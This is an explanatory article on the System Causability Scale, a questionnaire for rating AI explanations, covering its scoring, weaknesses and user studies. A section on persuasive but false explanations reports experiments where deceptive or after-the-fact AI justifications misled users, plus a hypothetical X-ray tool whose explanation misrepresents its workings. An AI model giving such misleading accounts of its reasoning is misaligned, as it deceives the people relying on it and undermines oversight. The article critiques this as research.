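# The System Causability Scale: a questionnaire for rating explanations given by AI systems

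## Causability and the usability questionnaire behind the scale

The System Causability Scale (SCS) is a questionnaire for rating the explanations that AI systems give of their results. Andreas Holzinger, André Carrington and Heimo Müller published it in January 2020 in the journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*. After working with an explanation, a user marks agreement or disagreement with ten statements. The answers produce a single score for the explanation, or for the interface that delivers it.

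The scale belongs to explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to show why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. By 2020 the field had many methods for producing explanations. Some colour the pixels that contributed most to an image's classification; others fit a simple model around a single prediction to show which inputs mattered there. But the field had no quick, common way to ask users whether these explanations helped them. Researchers had used proxies, such as the simplicity of an explanation or the time users took to respond. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) proposed measuring directly how useful users find an explanation.

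Holzinger, a computer scientist who led the Human-Centered AI Lab at the Medical University of Graz, had argued for years that medical AI should keep a human expert in the loop. His reason in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016) was that medicine often has small data sets and rare events, which leave fully automatic learning with too few examples.

### Explainability and causability

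Holzinger introduced the word "causability" with Georg Langs, Helmut Denk, Kurt Zatloukal and Müller in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019). They use "explainability" in a technical sense, for highlighting the parts of a model or its input that contributed to the model's accuracy in training or to a particular prediction. Causability is the extent to which an explanation brings a human expert to a set level of causal understanding, judged by how effective, efficient and satisfying the explanation is in a "specified context of use". The 2020 definition replaces "human expert" with "user", so ratings from non-experts count too. Neither term means causality, the relation between causes and effects, and *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) separates causability from its own subject for that reason.

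An example from pathology shows the difference between explainability and causability. When a neural network classifies a digitised slide of liver tissue as steatohepatitis, an inflammation of a fatty liver, a heatmap can mark the pixels that most influenced the output, which is enough for explainability. Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of the same disease. The pathologist listed a dozen findings, including fat in about 30% of the tissue, swollen cells near the centres of the liver's lobules, and white blood cells clustered around most of those swollen cells. The diagnosis ended with a question about the patient's drinking. Such findings differ in importance and are causally related in ways that a specialist learns over years of training. A heatmap may correctly highlight the swollen cells without showing how important they are or how they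 relate to the other findings.

Plass, Kargl and colleagues, including Holzinger and Müller, warn in their review *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023) that different techniques often produce different heatmaps for the same image. They also cite a melanoma classifier whose predictions were associated with surgical ink on the skin. A dermatologist would learn something important about the model from a heatmap that highlighted the ink, but nothing about the lesion.

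The 2019 paper modelled causability on usability. Just as usability measures the quality of use of an interface, causability was meant to measure the quality of explanations. The paper argued that an explainable model also needs an explanation interface that makes its results useful to the expert, and that people need a way to judge how good that interface is. Its introduction ended by pointing to an urgent need for a "systems causability scale".

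They had in mind something more ambitious than a short questionnaire. They adopted three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In their liver example, the first question (association) is what a feature on the slide reveals about a disease. The second (intervention) is whether a given treatment would cure the patient, and the third (counterfactuals) is whether it was the treatment that cured the patient. For each level, they wanted methods to measure whether an explanation was adequately detailed, took little time and effort, and satisfied the user. The SCS has an item on understanding causality but does not separate the three levels.

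### From ground truth to explanation

The 2020 paper puts a small formal model under the definitions. It begins with a statement *s*, such as a diagnosis, which either a human or a machine can make:

*s* = *f*(*r*, *k*, *c*)

Here *r* stands for representations of a fact that nobody has observed directly, called the ground truth. For instance, a stained slide represents the state of a patient's liver. Prior knowledge, *k*, is contained in the algorithm in a machine and may be explicit, implicit or tacit in a person. The context, *c*, is the runtime environment for a machine and the physical surroundings of the decision for a person. The person and the machine each build a model of the ground truth, and an explanation highlights the parts of that model that contributed to the statement.

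Ideally, the human and the machine would make the same statement from the same model, and that statement would agree with the ground truth. Holzinger and colleagues see two obstacles to this. First, ground truth is not always well defined, especially in medical diagnosis. Second, scientists' models are often based on causal mechanisms, whereas today's successful machine-learning models are based on correlation or related ideas of similarity and distance.

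The second obstacle produces the paper's main theoretical requirement. Causability concerns a person's causal understanding, so it always refers to a model that a human can understand. A pathologist who explains a diagnosis meets that condition automatically, because the explanation already comes in terms of a human model. A machine's explanation comes in terms of the machine's model, and if that model contains only correlations, it offers no causes for the user to grasp. To measure causability there, either the machine's model must itself be causal or someone must define a mapping between its parts and the parts of the human's model. (The 2020 text actually prints the symbol for the human model as the one that has to be causal. It then adds that most machine-learning algorithms fail the condition, which makes sense only for the machine's model, so this is probably a slip.)

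Plass and colleagues describe software for counting Ki-67 that comes close to having such a mapping. The Ki-67 index is the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that take up a certain stain, and pathologists use it to judge how actively a tumour's cells are multiplying. A program can mark each nucleus on the slide as positive or negative and compute the percentage from the marks. Pathologists already reason with these intermediate steps and can correct them by clicking on a misclassified cell. A network that went straight from pixels to a prognosis would have no such steps to show. Holzinger (2021) concedes in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* that even a good mapping does not guarantee understanding, which also depends on what the user already knows and expects.

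The formula matters less to the scale than its place in the paper suggests. The paper never specifies *f*, and none of the formula's terms enter the score. The questionnaire also has no step for checking that a mapping exists. A user can therefore raise the score by agreeing that an explanation helped with causality, even if the model behind it has learned only correlations.

### Whose property is it?

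In the 2019 abstract, causability is a property of a person and explainability is a property of a system. Holzinger said much the same in 2021, but referred to "human intelligence" instead of a person. This does not fit the definition, under which causability is how far an *explanation* succeeds with a person. The 2019 paper also describes causability as a measure of the interface's usability, so the word could describe a person, an explanation or an interface.

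The confusion affects how scores are interpreted. Suppose a senior pathologist rates a heatmap highly and a trainee rates it poorly. If causability is a property of the person, the scores show a difference between the two people, and the trainee may need teaching. If it is a property of the explanation, both scores measure the same quantity and it makes sense to average them.

Usability specialists had to solve the same problem. John Brooke created the System Usability Scale (SUS), the questionnaire on which the SCS was modelled, and chaired the group that wrote the international standard on usability, ISO 9241-11. In *SUS: A Retrospective* (2013), he says that under the standard, a thing is usable if it suits a particular user, task and environment, so usability is not a property of the thing itself. His example is the Unix command line, whose two-letter commands worked very well for computer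 scientists on noisy teleprinters that printed ten characters a second, but much less well for anyone else.

Causability, too, makes most sense as a relation between an explanation, a person and a context. Its definition mentions a "specified context of use", and Holzinger says in the Austrian Science Fund's *Human-centred artificial intelligence* that no universal explanation can suit everyone. Calling causability a "property of a person" is then a loose way of saying that understanding happens in people. On this reading, an SCS score means little without a description of who gave it and what they were trying to do.

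### Does causal understanding improve decisions?

In *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) agree that explanations showing only correlations are inadequate for doctors, and they call a mapping between explainability and causability crucial. But they doubt that measuring how causal an explanation is will necessarily help anyone make a medical decision. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen if the patient received it. Inferring this from explanations of an ordinary model is risky, because an intervention can change the statistical distribution of the inputs and violate the model's assumptions. Di Martino and Delmastro put their hopes in causal AI, which combines machine learning with formal causal inference.

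Holzinger's side can fairly reply that it never promised the SCS would lead to better decisions. The scale is meant to determine quickly whether an explanation or an interface suits its intended use, and it can be useful for that without improving treatment. The two camps also want similar things, since Holzinger and his co-authors called for research on structural causal models in 2019. Holzinger's more specific answer is the interactive interface, where an expert can ask "what if the cells are slightly bigger" and watch the result change. This helps the expert probe the model, but it does not settle the treatment question. A what-if query to a correlational model shows how the model's output would change, and the patient may respond differently, so the objection stands unless the underlying model is causal.

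There is also evidence that sound causal information can make decisions worse. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people in the United States how a new college student could best avoid gaining weight. Of those given no extra information, 88.8% chose the correct answer, compared with 82.7% of those who read a short causal text and 80.1% of those who saw a causal diagram. In a second experiment, on managing diabetes, causal information helped people with no personal experience of the disease and hurt those who had it.

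Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, found the same pattern with 337 people and four questions on health and finance. Accuracy was 61.6% with no information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. People did best when they relied entirely on either what they already knew or what the researchers gave them, and had trouble when they tried to reconcile the two. This is awkward for causability, because the mapping is meant to fit a machine's explanation into a person's own model of the subject.

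Neither experiment tested doctors or explanations of an AI system's output, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that familiarity with a topic, rather than real knowledge of it, made people's choices worse. A trained pathologist may well do better. Still, nobody can assume that greater self-reported causal understanding leads to better choices. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou and colleagues (2021) favour causal explanations but acknowledge, in light of work by Zheng and colleagues, that the question needs more research.

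### The System Usability Scale

Brooke devised the SUS in 1986 at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in Reading, England. Customers came to the laboratory for sessions of about half an hour, which left little time for questions. Brooke's team wrote 50 candidate statements and had twenty staff members, from secretaries to systems programmers, apply them to two programs, one very easy to use and the other almost impossible. The team kept ten statements whose answers correlated strongly with one another. Positive statements ("I thought the system was easy to use") alternate with negative ones ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"), so that people have to read each statement before answering.

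Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. A positive item contributes its rating minus 1, and a negative item contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the sum of these contributions by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Brooke says he chose this range for marketing reasons, because managers understood it more easily than one from 10 to 50. The range also leads people to mistake scores for percentages. In UXPA's *SUStisfied?*, Sauro (2011) reported an average score of 68, based on more than 5,000 users in almost 500 studies. A score of 70 was higher than the scores of only about 56% of the products tested.

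According to the 2020 paper that introduced the SCS, another drawback of the SUS is that it seems to measure two things. In 2009 James Lewis and Jeff Sauro had found two factors, meaning groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Eight items appeared to reflect usability, and items 4 and 10 appeared to reflect how easily people learn a system. Lewis and Sauro had already withdrawn that finding in 2017, in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, after analysing 9,156 completed questionnaires. They again found two factors, but the items divided by positive and negative wording, which is of little interest, and they advised researchers to treat the SUS as a measure of one thing.

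The SUS measures only perceived usability, which makes it an odd basis for a measure of causability. ISO 9241-11 divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. *Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* explains that evaluators typically measure the first two objectively, by task completion rates and times. Brooke designed the SUS to measure only satisfaction. Holzinger and colleagues included all three in their definition of causability but adopted a format that collects only opinions. In usability research, such opinions predict performance poorly. Sauro estimates that SUS scores predict only around 10% of it.

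## The ten questions and how the score is calculated

Holzinger and colleagues kept the format of the SUS but changed the statements to be about explanations. Each of the ten is a Likert item, a statement that people rate on an ordered scale, here from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases the items and matches each to the part of the definition of causability it fits best. The matching is a matter of judgement, because the 2020 paper does not assign items to parts of the definition.

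| Item | Statement, in paraphrase | Closest part of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data included all the relevant known causal factors, in enough detail | Causal understanding |
| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | Effectiveness in a context of use |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail when I wanted | None directly; a feature of the interface |
| 4 | I did not need support to understand the explanations | Efficiency |
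| 5 | The explanations helped me to understand causality | Causal understanding |
| 6 | I could use the explanations with what I already know | Effectiveness in a context of use |
| 7 | I did not find inconsistencies between explanations | None directly; a quality of the explanations |
| 8 | Most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly | Efficiency |
| 9 | I did not need more references, such as medical guidelines | Effectiveness |
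| 10 | I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner | Efficiency |

Only items 1 and 5 mention causes, and item 1 is about the data rather than the explanation. To answer item 1, a user has to know which causes of a disease are established and which of those the system's data covered. A specialist may know the first, but a patient would probably be guessing at both. Item 1 also combines completeness with precision, so someone who finds the data complete but imprecise has no clear answer. Item 5 is the closest to the central idea of causability, but it counts no more toward the score than the item on prompt delivery.

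Three items closely resemble SUS statements: needing support, inconsistency and how quickly most people would learn. The SUS statements about wanting to use a system frequently and feeling confident with it have no counterpart in the SCS, so no item directly covers satisfaction, although it is part of the definition of causability.

Several items depend on the interface. A printed heatmap would score low on item 3 however well it explained the result, because users cannot change its level of detail. Layout and vocabulary can affect items 4 and 8 as much as the content of the explanation does. This is consistent with the scale's purpose, but the total score does not separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the interface. Item 7 assumes that the user has seen more than one explanation. Item 9 gives the explanation a lower score if the user wants more references, so a careful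 doctor who wants to check a guideline would lower the total.

### One doctor and a heart-risk tool

The scoring rule is simple:

SCS = (sum of the ten ratings) / 50

Holzinger and colleagues illustrate the score with a single example, in which a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool. The tool estimates the risk that a patient without diabetes or evident cardiovascular disease will develop coronary artery disease within ten years. Its inputs are sex, age, smoking, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure and treatment for hypertension. In item order, the doctor's ratings were 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 5. They add up to 43, which gives a score of 43/50 = 0.86.

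The individual ratings are more interesting than the total. The doctor strongly agreed that the explanations helped with understanding causality, but was neutral on whether the data included all the relevant causal factors and on whether the explanations were usable with existing knowledge. The paper does not discuss this combination. It also does not describe the explanations the doctor saw or how a user could change their level of detail, although the doctor rated that item 5.

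A high rating on item 5, which covers causality, may not mean that the rater understood the causes correctly. For example, treatment for hypertension, one of the inputs, can indicate a higher risk of heart disease because it implies a history of high blood pressure, even though doctors prescribe it to lower that risk. Someone who mistook the treatment for a cause of heart disease could still give item 5 the top mark.

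The example shows that a doctor can complete the form and that the formula produces a number, but not whether a second doctor would agree or whether a worse explanation would get a lower score, since the doctor rated nothing else. Brooke, by contrast, tried the SUS statements on two very different programs. The Framingham tool is also an unusually easy case, with seven inputs that doctors already know, whereas Holzinger and colleagues designed the scale with opaque machine-learning models in mind. It is also unclear whether the doctor was independent. The paper refers readers to its acknowledgements for the doctor's identity, and the preprint thanks one physician there, from the Ottawa research institute where Carrington also worked. Holzinger and colleagues do call the example an illustration, and wrote that a medical evaluation study was under way.

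Their table of ratings labels item 4 "Need teacher/support" and item 9 "Needs references", the opposite of what the items state. A reader could take the 5 for item 4 to mean that the doctor badly needed help. An analyst who reversed both ratings because of the labels would get a total of 37 instead of 43, and a score of 0.74. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which reports SCS answers item by item, repeats the label for item 9 but prints the full statement beside it.

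### What the numbers mean next to SUS scores

SCS scores range from 0.20 to 1. The minimum is not 0 because ten ratings of 1 add up to 10, which is then divided by 50. Ten neutral answers give 0.60. SUS scores can start at 0 because SUS scoring includes a subtraction that the SCS omits. This arithmetic does not appear in the 2020 paper, but it follows from the two scoring rules.

To compare the scales, let *m* be the average rating per item, after reversing the SUS's negative items so that 5 is always the most favourable answer. The SCS score is *m*/5 and the SUS score is 25(*m* − 1). An SCS score therefore converts to the SUS range as follows:

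SUS equivalent = 125 × SCS − 25

| Average favourable rating | SCS score | Same answers on the SUS range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the lowest possible) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3.00 (all neutral) | 0.60 | 50 |
| 3.40 | 0.68 | 60 |
| 3.72 | 0.744 | 68 |
| 4.30 (the Framingham example) | 0.86 | 82.5 |
| 5.00 (the highest possible) | 1.00 | 100 |

Holzinger and colleagues mention 68 only as the average SUS score and give no norm for the SCS. In some later studies, 0.68 is nevertheless treated as an average SCS score. Even if the two questionnaires were interchangeable, this would be wrong, because an SCS score of 0.68 converts to a SUS score of 60. According to MeasuringU, Sauro's usability research company, a SUS score of 52 is at the 15th percentile and 68 is at the 50th, so 60 is well below the median.

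The correct conversion, 0.744, is not a norm for the SCS either. The SUS average comes from people who rated software on different statements, and people may rate explanations more or less generously. A norm for the SCS would have to come from a large collection of SCS scores.

Equal weighting also means that an explanation can score high on a scale named after causal understanding even if the user denies having gained any. If a user strongly disagrees with both items that mention causes and strongly agrees with the other eight, the ratings add up to 42, for a score of 0.84. That is almost the same as the Framingham tool's score.

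### Persuasive but false explanations

No item measures whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, or whether the user draws correct conclusions from it. This can matter a lot. Suppose a hospital program flags chest X-rays for pneumonia, but has actually learned to recognise images from the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients. A separate language model writes the explanations. For one patient, the explanation describes a shadow in the lower right lung, a fever and a raised white cell count, and includes a link to the relevant guideline and a button for more detail.

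The doctor finds this explanation clear, familiar and quick. Ratings of 4, 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 5 add up to 46, so the score is 0.92. But the explanation has given the doctor a false idea of how the program works. An accurate explanation, that the program had reacted to the type of scanner, would probably score lower because it names no cause of pneumonia and does not fit with anything the doctor knows about diagnosing it. It would still be far more useful to a hospital deciding whether to keep the program.

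Experiments with language models suggest that the case is not far-fetched. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group also saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards. In 83% of responses, people in this group said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was only 56.5% in the group that saw the reasoning trace, the text that the first model generated on the way to its answer. (A trace is not necessarily a faithful record of the model's workings, but the second model had no part in producing the answer at all.)

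People who saw the later justification accepted 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% of those who saw only the answer. With 25 people in each group, this gap could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the justifications did harm. The comparison with a group that saw arguments both for and against the answer is more informative. That group accepted the fewest wrong answers, 46.9%, but found the explanation helpful less often, in 72.4% of responses, so the explanation people rated most highly was not the one that best helped them catch mistakes.

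Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 people judge news headlines or trivia before and after feedback from an AI system. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or unexplained false labels did. But people found an explanation less credible when its conclusion did not follow from its premises. By analogy, SCS users might mark down an explanation that makes no sense, but they might not notice when a coherent one is false.

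The experiment closest to the SCS in format appears in *Why Would You Suggest That?* by Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024). They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. Participants rated on a five-point agreement scale whether each response made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. Responses with deliberately false justifications scored no differently from the others. When the same people ranked responses side by side, they trusted those with false justifications less. An SCS user who sees only one explanation can't make this comparison.

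None of these experiments used the SCS. Holzinger and colleagues could also reply that they set out to measure how useful users find an explanation, and that developers can check separately whether it is true to the model. That is reasonable if somebody does the second check, because otherwise an explanation may get a high SCS score for being well written even if it misrepresents the model. A developer could change the input that an explanation names and see whether the output changes, or ask users to predict the system's answer in a new case.

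### Should some items be negative?

Agreeing with any SCS item raises the score. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and the SCS does nothing to offset it. Someone who answers 4 to everything without reading scores 50 on the SUS, the middle of the scale, because the positive and negative items cancel out. The same answers give a score of 0.80 on the SCS, and a researcher cannot tell this person from a satisfied user.

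The best reply comes from research on the SUS. MeasuringU describes an experiment in which Lewis and Sauro rewrote the negative SUS items as positive ones. They had 213 people in the United States try two tasks on one of seven websites and then fill in either version. Average scores were statistically indistinguishable, and people gave almost the same number of agreeing answers on both versions (an average of 1.64 on the original and 1.66 on the positive one). Besides producing a second factor in SUS data, mixed wording led to mistakes. Some users forgot to switch direction and agreed with a negative statement, and researchers had scored 3 of 27 existing SUS data sets incorrectly. Sauro advises against negative items in new usability questionnaires.

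*Development and Psychometric Validation of a Positively Worded German Version* (2024) tested several versions of the SUS with 877 people and 12 websites, and an all-positive version performed best. Brooke, who alternated positive and negative items in the original SUS, wrote in 2013 that he might do things differently if he were starting again.

This makes the all-favourable wording defensible, but the evidence comes from websites, where someone who cannot find the price of a car knows that the search has failed. A person who misunderstands an explanation may not realise it, and may be more inclined to agree that it was clear. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with explanations to find out.

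The SCS also has one of the drawbacks of negative wording without its benefit. Items 4, 7 and 9 all contain "did not". A user who needed help, for example, has to disagree with the statement that they did not need it, which is easy to get wrong in a hurry. The all-positive SUS avoids this with phrases such as "I could use the website without the support of a technical person".

### Adding up ordered answers

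Likert answers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but the distances between them may not be equal. The step from "neutral" to "agree" may represent a smaller change of opinion than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", yet the SCS adds one point for each. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion, closely following Jamieson's *Likert scales* (2004). Jamieson argues that means and standard deviations are inappropriate for such data and that researchers should use medians, modes or the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. She paraphrases an earlier argument that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". Dividing a total by 50 is equivalent to taking a mean and rescaling it, so the objection also applies to the SCS formula.

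Statisticians have disputed for decades whether ordinal answers should be added up. Jamieson acknowledges the view that sample size and the distribution of the answers matter more than whether the data are strictly ordinal. Others argue that a total over several items behaves more like a true measurement than a single answer does, and that common statistical tests usually still work. The System Usability Scale (SUS) also adds up its answers, and researchers have found its totals useful for comparing products.

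Adding up the answers is easier to justify for the SUS than for the SCS, however. In Brooke's original trial, answers to the SUS statements correlated with one another at 0.7 to 0.9, positively or negatively, and he did not intend any single statement to diagnose a problem. The 2020 paper reports no correlations for the SCS, and an explanation could easily do well on some SCS items and badly on others, since they cover such different things as speed, references and causal understanding. A designer who learns that users wanted more references knows what to fix, but couldn't work that out from a total of 0.70. Reporting the spread of answers to each item alongside the total would preserve that information and partly answer Jamieson's objection.

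## What user studies with the scale have found

The most detailed SCS results come from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, published by Jack Furby and three co-authors in December 2025. They studied concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first predict features a person can name (the concepts) and then predict a label from those features alone. A model for identifying birds, for instance, might predict wing colour and beak shape, and then the species. Users can correct a concept with a slider and see whether the label changes. This comes close to the mapping between machine and human models that Holzinger and colleagues asked for.

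### Clinicians and Blackjack players

In the first of two experiments, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. They could see the model's answer, the concepts it had predicted (such as "plaque" or "scale") and a slider for each concept. Half also saw saliency maps, a type of heatmap. At the end they answered the ten SCS items, and the average score was 0.68. The item averages fit 11 completed questionnaires rather than 12, so one clinician probably did not answer.

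In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. In all but the first game, a model recognised the cards and recommended a move. Furby and colleagues divided the players into eight groups, four using a model that was about 99% accurate and four using one that was about 81% accurate. With each model, one group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the concepts (such as the total value of the player's cards), a third had concepts and sliders, and a fourth had concepts, sliders and saliency maps.

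Players who saw the accurate model's concepts gave an average score of 0.78 and chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 0.74 and 84.6% for players who saw only its recommendations. With the less accurate model, players who saw concepts gave an average score of 0.74 and chose the best move 81.4% of the time, compared with 0.71 and 78.1% for players who saw only recommendations.

Concepts therefore seem to have helped people play, but the evidence is not strong. Furby and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 for the improvement in accuracy, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They used a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would have given a p-value above 0.05. They report no test of the difference in SCS scores.

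The table gives the average ratings for eight of the ten items. Both groups of players in it used the accurate model.

| Item, in short | Clinicians, no saliency maps | Clinicians, saliency maps | Players, no explanation | Players, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data included the causal factors | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 3.92 |
| 2. Understood the explanations | 3.33 | 4.20 | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| 3. Could change the level of detail | 3.67 | 2.60 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
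| 4. Did not need support | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.92 | 3.77 |
| 5. Helped me understand causality | 3.17 | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.62 |
| 6. Could use with what I know | 3.50 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.23 |
| 7. Found no inconsistencies | 3.17 | 2.80 | 3.77 | 4.15 |
| 10. Timely and efficient | 3.67 | 3.20 | 4.08 | 4.15 |
| SCS score | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Saliency maps made almost no difference to the clinicians' total score (0.68 versus 0.67), but ratings on individual items differed a lot. Clinicians with the maps reported understanding the explanations better and needing less support. They also gave much lower ratings for control over the level of detail, although both groups had the same sliders. This is probably because they rarely used the sliders, making 11 adjustments compared with 82 in the other group. With five or six people in each group, some of these differences are probably due to chance,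 but the total score alone would not show any of them.

The clinicians' scores also showed no sign of misplaced trust. When clinicians left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model on 81.8% of images, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs in the study. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, but clinicians may also have left the sliders alone when the model was plainly right, which would make the gap less worrying. Clinicians who never used the sliders gave almost the same average score (0.67) as those who did (0.68).

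### High scores without an explanation

The players who saw only recommendations rated the explanations even though they had been given none. On average, they agreed that they had understood the explanations. They were slightly more likely than the players with concepts to say that they had not needed support to understand them. Furby and colleagues call the group's score of 0.74 surprising. They suggest that scores were so similar because each participant saw only one version and could not rank it against the others.

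Part of the answer is probably that players who had never seen the concepts did not know they were missing. Blackjack may also have made explanations seem unnecessary, since the rules were on the screen and few players would need a reason for a recommendation to stop drawing cards at 19. Some players may have supplied the reason themselves and then rated how well they understood it. Others may have rated the whole program, or tended to agree with favourable statements. The SCS has no "does not apply" option, so the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

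Given the control group's score, only about 0.04 of the 0.78 can be credited to the concepts, which is two points out of a possible 50. Without a control group, the 0.78 would have looked like strong approval of the concepts. Most researchers who use the SCS have no such control group, so they cannot tell how much of a good score is due to their explanations.

The results for individual items support the scale more than the totals do. With the accurate model, the two largest differences are on the items about causes, 1 and 5, which together account for well over half of the gap in the total. An explanation made of meaningful parts should help on these items, and the other items diluted the effect. With the less accurate model, though, only item 1 rose by a similar amount, while the rating for understanding causality (item 5) went from 3.38 to 3.46.

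Ratings of item 3 also reflected a real difference between the interfaces. The four groups of players without sliders rated it 2.31 to 2.77 on average, while the groups with sliders rated it 3.00 or more.

### A false alarm about phishing

If seeing only one version hides differences, each person can rate several instead. Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024) did this in *APOLLO* with warnings about phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other personal information. Their tool uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to classify an email and write a short explanation of what makes it dangerous. They recruited 20 people online and showed each person four emails, each with a warning. The participants filled in the SCS after every warning. The researchers kept the questionnaire's original wording, so participants had to say whether a phishing warning needed more references such as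 "medical guidelines".

Three of the emails were phishing. The fourth was a genuine message from Facebook, which the tool had correctly classified as safe. Desolda and colleagues made the tool write a warning anyway, to simulate a false alarm. People read in the warning that a link labelled "protect your account" led to a different, suspicious website.

| Reason given in the warning | Was the email phishing? | SCS score | Standard deviation |
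|---|---|---|---|
| The link is a string of numbers | Yes | 0.835 | 0.094 |
| The link leads to a very new domain | Yes | 0.829 | 0.098 |
| ".com" is in the wrong place in the link | Yes | 0.804 | 0.131 |
| The link does not go where it says | No | 0.791 | 0.112 |

The false warning got the lowest score and the lowest trust rating. Desolda and colleagues see this as a sign that people may notice when an explanation is wrong. But the differences between the warnings were not statistically significant, and the false one scored only 0.013 below the next lowest. Its score of almost 0.8 is more striking, given that the explanation was false. When asked what the warning meant they should do, 61.9% answered that they should not continue to the website, compared with 76.2% for each of the other warnings. Most people therefore took the false warning seriously, although the email was harmless.

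Desolda and colleagues compared the scores with the Mann-Whitney test, which treats them as coming from different people. But the same 20 people rated all four warnings, so a test for paired ratings might have detected smaller differences.

If the Blackjack players' scores had standard deviations similar to these, the difference between the mean scores of two groups of 13 would have a standard error of roughly 0.04. The gap between 0.74 and 0.78 is no bigger than that, so it could easily be due to chance.

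The item about changing the level of detail again had the lowest average rating, 3.4. Desolda and colleagues reasonably conclude that some users may want more detail on demand. But 3.4 is above neutral, and participants were looking at a fixed text in an online survey, so quite a few must have agreed that they could change the level of detail when they could not. This is further evidence that some of the approval in SCS scores has little to do with the content of the items.

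### Small panels of specialists

The scale originated in medicine, where studies have used few raters. In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022) evaluated their own website, which uses a neural network to predict whether early tongue cancer will return in or near its original site. They invited 16 specialists and 11 replied: five cancer researchers, three machine-learning researchers, a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon. The average SCS score was 0.74. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), an Italian translation of the scale, mistakenly describes the 11 raters as pathologists.

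Alabi and colleagues treat this as evidence that the tool explains its predictions well, but their sample makes it hard to agree. They chose participants who had recently published research on machine learning for predicting the outcome of oral or head and neck cancer. These participants already knew what the inputs meant, may have been well disposed to this kind of tool, and saw only one version of it. The doctors the website is ultimately meant for may find it much harder to follow.

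The paper also misinterprets some items. It uses item 7, about inconsistencies between explanations, as a measure of the model's soundness, and 63.6% of the raters agreed with that item. But a model can give consistent explanations for bad predictions. The paper also uses item 3, about being able to change the level of detail, as a measure of completeness, but information can be incomplete even when users can change its level of detail.

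Ng, Oehring and colleagues (2023), in *Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings*, planned to use even fewer raters. Their protocol describes a randomised trial in Berlin of a system that recommends treatments for liver cancer. The trial was to include 1,200 patients, but only three specialist physicians would fill in the SCS. One hypothesis is that the system's reports are more explainable than those of conventional meetings. However, the stated test is only whether the system's average score reaches 0.8, which could happen even if its reports were no more explainable than those of a meeting. Each physician would also have a large effect on the result. If one of the three rated six items one step lower, the average would fall by 0.04.

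Interviewing raters can reveal things that a score would miss. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had seven health professionals assign patients to intensive care, a ward or home treatment in a simulated pandemic with too few beds. A software agent advised them in one round, shared the patients with them in another and made all the decisions in a third. After each round, participants answered the SCS items, with only the last one slightly shortened. The researchers did not calculate a total score but used the answers to decide what to ask in interviews.

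The interviews showed that most participants had barely read the explanations during the task. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Another assumed the agent's advice reflected what other doctors would do and so ignored its reasons. All seven still described the explanations as useful afterwards. Van der Waa and colleagues report that in the third round, the five who said they had read the explanations gave an average rating of 3.67 for help in understanding causality. However, five whole-number ratings cannot produce that average.

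Like the Blackjack players, some of these professionals approved of explanations they had made little use of. An explanation that takes too long to read is not much help in an emergency, even if it seems good in hindsight. Item 10 covers whether explanations arrived in a timely manner, but an explanation can arrive on time and still be too long, so a researcher who relied on the questionnaire alone could easily have missed the problem.

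### Changing the questions

Other researchers have added or removed items. Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues (2024), in *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a way to check whether software that detects deepfakes (faked or manipulated video, images or audio) meets requirements for high-risk AI systems. They drew these requirements from the European Union's AI Act and related guidelines, assigned the SCS items to them, and added five questions. The new questions ask whether the algorithm has been published, whether experts in the field accept it, whether repeating the analysis gave the same result, whether the user could explain the decision to another operator, and whether the user could explain it to a person affected by it.

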